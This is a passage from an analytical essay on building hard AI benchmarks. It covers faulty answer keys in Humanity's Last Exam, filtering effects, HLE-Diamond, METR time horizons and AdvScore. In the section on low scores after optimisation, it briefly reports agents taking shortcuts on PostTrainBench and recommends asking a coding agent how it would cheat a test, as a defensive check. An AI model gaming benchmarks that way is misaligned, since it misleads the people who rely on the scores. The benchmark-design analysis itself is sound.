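FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI systems for science, had reported a higher figure in July 2025. It checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions using human experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers, and estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers. It partly blamed the original review, which did not require reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The two estimates count different things, because an expert may accept an answer that some published result contradicts, and a paper found by an agent may not be conclusive.

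By the wrong-key calculation, the filter could have produced error rates of this size even if the question writers were fairly careful. If the models almost never match a wrong key, a filter that passes 19% of attempts multiplies the share of wrong keys by about five. An error rate of 3% among the drafts would then become about 15% among the questions that passed, unless the reviewers rejected a larger share of the faulty questions than of the sound ones.

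Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts checked each question's wording, answer and worked solution, and several leading models attempted the question eight times. An internal panel then made the decision, and only 668 questions came through unchanged. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, models suggested others, and a final panel chose which version to keep. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The panel could not settle the other 689, many of them in subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where disputes are hard to resolve.

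One of the repaired questions is about speculative decoding, a method for speeding up a language model in which a small model drafts the next few words and a large model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. In theory, the rate is exactly 100%, since the two sets of probabilities are identical. A model that reasoned correctly about the method would have answered 100%, and the filter would have counted that as a failure.

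The count of 1,143 revisions overstates how many scores were wrong, because many revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not used in grading. Zhai and colleagues do not report how many revisions affected scores, but their results allow an estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or answer changed, and 9.95 points on the whole test. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the test. The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models.

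This share also makes it possible to calculate how the models did on the questions whose wording and answer stayed the same:

| Model | Faulty questions, before repair | The same questions, after repair | Other questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 43% | 24% |

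After repair, the faulty questions were easier than the others for every model in the table. The difference was large for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 43% of the repaired questions but only 24% of the rest. We would expect this if many ordinary questions got into the test because their answer keys were wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the repaired questions also fell, from 63% before the repairs to 28% after, so many of its confident "mistakes" had probably been right answers.

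There are two reasons to discount this a little. Models helped find the faults and suggest repairs, so the new answer keys may favour the answers that models tend to give. The comparison group also includes the 689 unsettled questions, and any wrong keys among them would make the group look harder than it is.

### The noise ceiling, and what it hides

If a perfect model loses a point for every expert disagreement in Phan and colleagues' estimate, the noise ceiling is about 85%. Zhai and colleagues' results imply a similar or lower ceiling. They found faults in about 26% of the questions, but a fault doesn't always make a right answer count as wrong. On the repaired questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score before the repairs was 39% of its score afterwards, and GPT-5.2's was 28%. At those rates, a perfect model would lose 16 to 19 points to the faults, which puts the ceiling at 81% to 84%. If the unsettled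 questions are faulty as often as the rest, the ceiling drops to between 74% and 78%.

Together, these estimates put the ceiling at around 75% to 85%. The leading model's latest score on Scale's list, 54.8%, would then mean that it solves between 64% and 73% of the sound questions. It would have 20 to 30 points left to gain on the original test, rather than the 45 that separate it from 100%.

Wrong answer keys also make progress look slower than it is, and on this test they distort the trend more than the filter does. The 47 points gained since launch correspond to between 55 and 62 points on sound questions, so the faults hide about 8 to 15 points of progress. The handicap of the models used in the filter adds perhaps two points to the measured gain. Correcting this series for the filter but not for the keys therefore gives a slope that is too low.

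### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The makers have published two successors to the original test, and scores on either one can't be compared directly with scores on the original. The first, HLE-Rolling, is a copy of the test that the Center for AI Safety keeps updating. It had 2,477 questions, 394 of them with images, when *FUSE* (2026) used it to study how programs can check models' answers. The second, released on 17 September 2026, followed a year of corrections by the makers and outside experts. According to Scale Labs, the makers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. They want researchers to be able to switch to this version when models reach the noise ceiling of the original.

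Corrections raise scores and harder questions lower them, so the two changes can cancel out. Suppose a model scores 55% on the original 2,500 questions and 63% after the corrections, which is 1,575 right answers. The makers then replace 250 questions that it solves with 250 others, of which it solves 50. It now has 1,375 right answers, or 55% again. A chart that joined the two versions would show no break, even though both the answer keys and the difficulty had changed.

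Replacing easy questions also adds a new filter. If the makers judged a question easy because recent models solved it, the set is now filtered against those models, as it was against GPT-4o and o1 in 2024. A reader then has to fill in the filter checklist again. Because the set keeps changing, a score on HLE-Rolling means little without the version's date.

HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, which the makers selected and refined with help from researchers in the relevant fields. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 500 test reasoning and 500 test knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its index. The company reported that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%.

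Opus 5.5's 68% looks like a gain of more than 12 points in a few months over Claude Fable 5's 55.5% on the original set. Part of that gain presumably comes from a better model, but changes to the questions would also move the score. The makers had cleaned the set, which should raise scores. They had also set a fixed balance between reasoning and knowledge questions, which matters because the leading models score lower on knowledge. Opus 5.5 scored 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge, and Astra scored 78% and 50%. If 70% of the questions had tested reasoning, the same models would have scored 72% and almost 70%.

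HLE-Diamond also includes images with 272 of its 1,000 questions, while Artificial Analysis' scores on the original test covered only the 2,158 questions without images. A model that can't process images now receives only the text of those 272 questions, but Artificial Analysis still counts them in the model's score. Such a model could fall many points behind on the new test without having got worse at anything. Artificial Analysis states that scores on the two tests are not directly comparable. To link them, someone would have to run several of the older models on HLE-Diamond and start a new series of scores from there.

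### The makers' remark about 50%

In January 2025, when the best of the models used to filter the questions scored 8%, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year. Their suggestion is a useful test of how to read a low launch score, because someone who took 8% as a measure of how far models were from answering expert questions would have thought it absurd.

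The prediction that models could pass 50% by the end of 2025 was about half a year too optimistic. The best score on Scale's leaderboard at the end of 2025 was Gemini 3 Pro's 37.5%. On 1 May 2026 the leader was still at 46.4%, and models passed 50% on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard by the summer.

Much of the shortfall came from errors in the answer keys. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 40.4% on the text questions before Zhai and colleagues repaired the test and 48.2% afterward. The second score is within two points of the level that the test's makers had thought plausible.

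## How to build a hard test whose first scores can be trusted

Test builders discard easy questions because a question that every model solves adds the same amount to every score. Even opponents of filtering accept this. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, reckon that a few thousand questions are enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the errors, but they say detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions. (Ten times as many would do if the two models also disagreed on a tenth as many questions, but few builders could afford even that.)

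Expert time is scarce too. Suppose a builder can pay specialists for 500 hours, and each answer key takes an hour to check. If current models already solve 80% of the questions, checking a random selection would use about 400 of those hours on questions that leave little room to measure improvement.

A test also stays useful longer if its first scores are low. Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, recalls that scores on the language tests GLUE and SuperGLUE rose so fast that large gains became hard to show, and people stopped using the tests. Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compares a good benchmark to the small checks that programmers write for code that doesn't work yet. He argues that the best models should fail it at first, because researchers can use the failures to see what is missing and work on it.

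Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, recommends the hardest tests. Chen's *State of Benchmarks* quotes him telling builders to "think of benchmarks that would have systems achieving -200% at launch". He means questions so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero. Press (2026) also argues that a first score near zero shows models have not memorised the answers.

These are arguments for hard tests, and filtering is only the easiest way to make one. SWE-bench consists of real problems from public software projects, and Konwinski still reported a top score of just 12.5% in May 2024. Filtering also doesn't show whether questions are as far out of reach as Press wants, since some of the logged failures will be bad luck. His point about memorised answers is also weaker for a filtered set, because the makers will have removed any question whose answer the filter model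 had memorised.

### Questions that fool live models

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) makes a fuller case for choosing questions that models fail. By then, models had passed the human score on several standard tests but still failed on simple examples that those tests missed. The Dynabench platform took the method of Adversarial NLI, which uses rounds of questions against ever stronger models, and extended it to other tasks. The paper argues that a model's worst case matters more than its average one if people will use the model in a critical system.

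They also report the share of all human-submitted examples that were confirmed as model errors, which is more useful than the model's score on its own failures. This share was between 33% and 44% on their first four tasks. The submitted examples include ones the model got right, so the share isn't bound to be extreme. But it depends on how skilled the writers are and how much help they get, so it's hard to compare between tasks.

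The obvious objection is cost. A question for Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, two ordinary tests of the same kind. Kiela and colleagues hoped the test would last long enough to make up for the extra cost, and it has outlasted most tests of its time. They recommend using several models with different designs, adding ordinary questions and keeping the older rounds in use, so that the test doesn't depend too heavily on one model. They admit they can't guarantee that the questions will suit future models.

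### What a filter throws away

Bowman and Dahl reply that collecting failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. One of their objections is that a filter removes questions that test abilities the task needs, just because the filter model already has those abilities.

Suppose a reading test has 500 questions that depend on the word "not" and 500 that need arithmetic. The filter model solves 95% of the first kind and 40% of the second, so removing the questions it solves leaves 25 about "not" and 300 that need arithmetic. A later model that could no longer handle "not" at all would lose at most 8 points on the filtered set, but up to 50 on the original pool.

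They also object that a filtered test rewards models for being different rather than better. For example, suppose the filter removed 600 questions from a pool of 1,000:

| | Removed questions solved | Kept questions solved | Score on the pool | Score on the filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 570 of 600 | 200 of 400 | 77% | 50% |
| Model Y | 510 of 600 | 230 of 400 | 74% | 57.5% |

Model Y comes first on the published test because most of its extra errors are on questions the makers threw away. A developer could aim for this, as Bowman and Dahl suggest, by training a model on none of the text used to train the filter model, so that the two models make mistakes on different questions.

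One proposal is to keep an ordinary test for routine use and hold occasional contests in which people try to fool each of several systems, scoring each system by how hard it was to fool. Every system then faces questions aimed at its own weaknesses, so no single system is at a disadvantage.

### Low scores after optimisation

Goel thinks builders should minimise the score a model can reach after people have tried hard to raise it, not the score at launch. He suggests imagining a model trained on similar questions until it scores 90%, and asking what it still couldn't do. If it still couldn't do most of the task, the test has a shortcut.

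Goel reports that a model can answer at least half of the questions in MMMU-Pro without the images, although the test is supposed to require them. He also cites PostTrainBench, which gives an AI agent ten hours on one chip to improve a small language model. People read it as a measure of how well AI can improve itself, but in most runs the two leading agents trained the small model on written reasoning from stronger models, which can't work at the frontier, where no stronger model exists.

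Builders can look for shortcuts before launch. Goel recommends training a small model on similar questions and reading its output, or giving a coding agent the test's code and data and asking how it would cheat. He says shortcuts matter even if current models don't use them, because later models will once developers start optimising for the test. Closing them early, he says, keeps a test useful for longer.

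One kind of filter that fits this advice well is to hide the question or the image, run several models on what is left, and discard only the items they still get right. This removes shortcuts but keeps questions that the models solve properly, so it doesn't force the launch score to zero. It needs several models because a shortcut that one model can't use may still work for others, as the legal multiple-choice test showed.

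### Ranking models on a filtered set

A defender of filtering can reply that a test only has to put models in the right order. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes the traditional purpose of a benchmark as ranking the models of competing developers. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends treating tests that mix many kinds of question as loose orderings, without extending their trend lines. A false zero does little harm to a reader who follows that advice, because they aren't measuring how far scores are from zero.

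This defence works well for comparisons between outside models whose scores are far apart. It doesn't work for the filter models and their relatives, which nearly always fell in rank in the experiment by Phang and colleagues, or for models with close scores, as the example of models X and Y shows. The makers would also have to stop claiming that AI can do only a few percent of the task, since that claim treats the filtered set as a sample of the task.

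### What each safeguard costs

A builder who wants to keep the benefits of filtering has several ways to limit the damage.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on one set of runs and report another | No false zero | One more run of each filter model, and a less striking headline |
| Require repeated failures | Fewer chance failures | A larger pool, a higher share of wrong keys, and stricter selection for the filter models' weaknesses |
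| Use several unrelated filter models, and mark them in the results | No single model carries the whole handicap | Fewer outside models to compare at launch |
| Keep and publish a random sample of the discarded questions | Scores for the whole pool | Running every new model on a few hundred easier questions |
| Audit the keys after filtering | A higher noise ceiling | Expert time on every surviving question |
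| Choose questions by human difficulty, or by the task itself | No model's failures decide what stays | Human testing, and perhaps a high first score |

New runs are the cheapest of these steps, and there is rarely a reason to skip them. Requiring repeated failures is harder to justify. It makes the rebound smaller, but a launch score from a new run already includes the rebound. With a small budget, it is usually better to filter on one attempt, report scores from new runs, and spend the rest on checking the answer keys.

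If the panel of filter models includes the best model from every leading developer, no strong outside model is left for comparison at launch, and the test's makers can't measure how much the filter lowered the panel's scores. They can avoid this by leaving one strong model out of the panel.

The random sample also addresses Bowman and Dahl's complaint about lost abilities. A new model that does well on the hard questions but has got worse at the easy ones will do badly on the sample. The makers should publish the two scores separately, since an average would depend on how many easy questions they included.

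Auditing questions after filtering them saves money. In the earlier example, 216 of 1,000 questions survived the filter. Checking only those takes about a fifth of the work, and would still find all 20 wrong answer keys if the filter model's answers never matched one. Careful grading also matters, according to Wei, because a developer who finds a model's right answers marked wrong may dismiss the whole test.

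### Tasks chosen by how long people take

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, built its main test without selecting for model failures. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) complain in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that test makers often select tasks "that current models struggle with compared to humans", which biases comparisons between models and people. They name HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples.

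Their own suite had 170 tasks, most of them in software:

- 66 very short ones, which take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.
- 97 from a collection called HCAST, which take between a minute and 30 hours. The makers aimed for realistic tasks rather than the hardest possible ones.
- 7 research problems that take an expert about eight hours each.

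Seventy-one short tasks were written without running any model, and the five that more than one person had failed were then dropped. This selection was based on people's results, so it could not push any model's score down.

METR timed people on most of the tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the time a task takes people, the model's chance of success is σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h*, which METR calls the model's time horizon, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and it doubled about every seven months in between.

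A first score on this scale is meaningful by itself because it refers to human working time, not to what an earlier model failed. The scale needs easy tasks. In a discussion of *notes on the long tasks metr paper from a hcast task*, a critic had recalculated the trend on part of the suite and got a much later forecast. A respondent pointed out that this selection had removed all the tasks under a minute. Models from before 2023 then failed everything, so no curve could be fitted to them and the trend became far noisier. Filtering out the tasks that modern models solve would cause the same problem.

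The method takes a lot of human time. METR used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and still had to estimate the times for 21 tasks. The times also depend on who does the work. When METR tried five problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The times come only from successful attempts, which makes the long tasks look shorter than they are. Similarly, choosing questions that experts got right inflates the experts' scores on GPQA Diamond.

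The suite also has an upper limit, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Tasks can also be hard for reasons other than length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the "messiest" half of the tasks, those most like real work. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the lower scores but found that performance improved at a similar rate on both halves.

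Other builders get low first scores by choosing a kind of task that models find hard. According to the launch announcement quoted in Willison (2025), language models on their own scored 0% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. At least two people had solved each puzzle in two attempts or fewer, so impossible questions could not explain the score.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that benchmarks no longer work when they consist of text-only questions that experts can answer in a few hours and a program can grade. It recommends giving up at least one of these features. For instance, Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first shows each part. The best models scored about 40%. Builders can also use longer projects, work that needs human judges, or problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI warns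 that such tests take more time and money.

Choosing a whole type of task because models are bad at it is still selection, but a mild kind, as when BIG-Bench Hard chose its tasks. If the builder then writes the individual questions without checking them against a model, no question is included just because a model happened to get it wrong once.

### Humanity's First Exam

A test built partly from failures can also produce high first scores. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that should be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt.

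The makers still built the test from seed questions that models had failed. A question qualified as a seed if at least one of five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5) answered it wrong at least once in four runs. One wrong answer in 20 was therefore enough. A question that all five models solve 98% of the time still has a 33% chance of qualifying, so models can score high even on questions that models had failed.

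The makers used strict scoring to leave room for improvement. They grouped the questions into families of four similar ones, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly in all four runs. On this measure, the top five models averaged 85.8%. A model that was right 97% of the time, with randomly scattered errors, would pass only 61% of families, because each requires 16 right answers. The real errors must therefore cluster in a minority of families, which suggests persistent weaknesses more than bad luck. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were on questions about visual perception.

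Leading models are probably unreliable on less than 14% of ordinary easy questions, because the makers kept only candidates that at least one of the five models had missed, and required that a failure look absurd. They could measure the filter's effect by comparing scores on the seeds with scores on the other three questions in each family, if they didn't select those three for failure too.

### AdvScore: hard for models, answerable by people

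A model's failures don't show whether people can answer the questions. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, introduce AdvScore, a measure that accounts for how both people and AI models perform. They give both groups the same questions, then fit a formula from item response theory, which is used in educational testing. It assigns each person or model a skill *β*, and each question a difficulty *θ* and a discriminability *γ*. The chance of a right answer is σ(*γ*(*β* − *θ*)), which is 50% when skill equals difficulty. If *γ* is large, a little more skill makes a right answer much more likely. If *γ* is near zero, skill hardly matters, which often means the question is ambiguous.

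The score for a question then takes three steps:

1. Find the margin *μ*, which is the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled AI model does. "Skilled" means above average for the people or models tested.
2. Divide *μ* by 1 + *δ*, where *δ* measures how much the best people differ in their chances of answering correctly. This penalises questions that divide experts.
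3. Multiply by 1 + *κ*, a bonus for questions that separate skilled from unskilled. Sung and colleagues calculate *κ* from the area under a curve, but for this formula the area equals *γ*, so *κ* is 1 − *e*^(−*γ*).

A test's AdvScore is the average over its questions. A positive score means that people have the advantage, and a negative one means that models do. Sung and colleagues compared four tests whose makers had meant them to be hard for models, using ten models released up to 2024:

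| Test | Margin (*μ*) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA, trivia by skilled writers | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe, trivia | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2, fact-checking | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle, two-step general knowledge | −0.12 | −0.21 |

AdvScore catches two of the faults that a filter lets through. If the answer key is wrong, people who know the subject miss the question too, so the margin between people and models is small. If the filter model failed by chance, new answers from the models will show that they can usually solve the question. A weakness that only the filter model has is harder to detect, because it shows up only if most of the models tested are outside models.

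Test makers can also use AdvScore to decide when to retire a test. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but that score fell sharply over the next four years, and the scores of FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022. AdvQA's score declined least, though Sung and colleagues built that test themselves and gave prizes to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScore.

The main drawback of AdvScore is that it requires human answers. AdvQA has only 182 questions, but Sung and colleagues collected 1,839 responses to them, about ten per question. For research-level mathematics or medicine, the responses would have to come from specialists. AdvScore is also the wrong measure for a test of things people can't do.

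### What the paper should report

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues compiled 46 good practices for benchmarks in general and checked 24 benchmarks against them. A test built from models' failures needs some additional checklist items, including several measurements that only its makers can easily take. The table shows these items for an imaginary test. Its outside model, D, scores 17% on the published questions but solves about 75% of all the sound questions the makers collected.

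| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| Pool and published set | 2,000 questions collected, 1,520 too easy, 60 with faulty keys, 420 published |
| Filter models | A, B and C, from three developers, with exact versions, prompts and dates |
| Rule | Two attempts per model; a question stays if all six answers are wrong |
| Edits | None after an author saw a model's answer |
| Filter models' launch scores, marked as such | A 6%, B 8%, C 9%, averaged over five new runs |
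| Outside model's launch score | D 17%, averaged over five runs |
| Score on discarded questions | D 91%, on a published random sample of 200 |
| Estimated score on the pool | D 75%, leaving out the 60 faulty questions |
| Key audit | Two experts checked all 480 survivors without knowing which answer was official |
| Human score | 62%, from specialists who had no part in choosing the questions |
| What separates kept from discarded questions | Kept questions usually need three or more steps of reasoning |
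| Known shortcuts | D scores 3% with the questions hidden |
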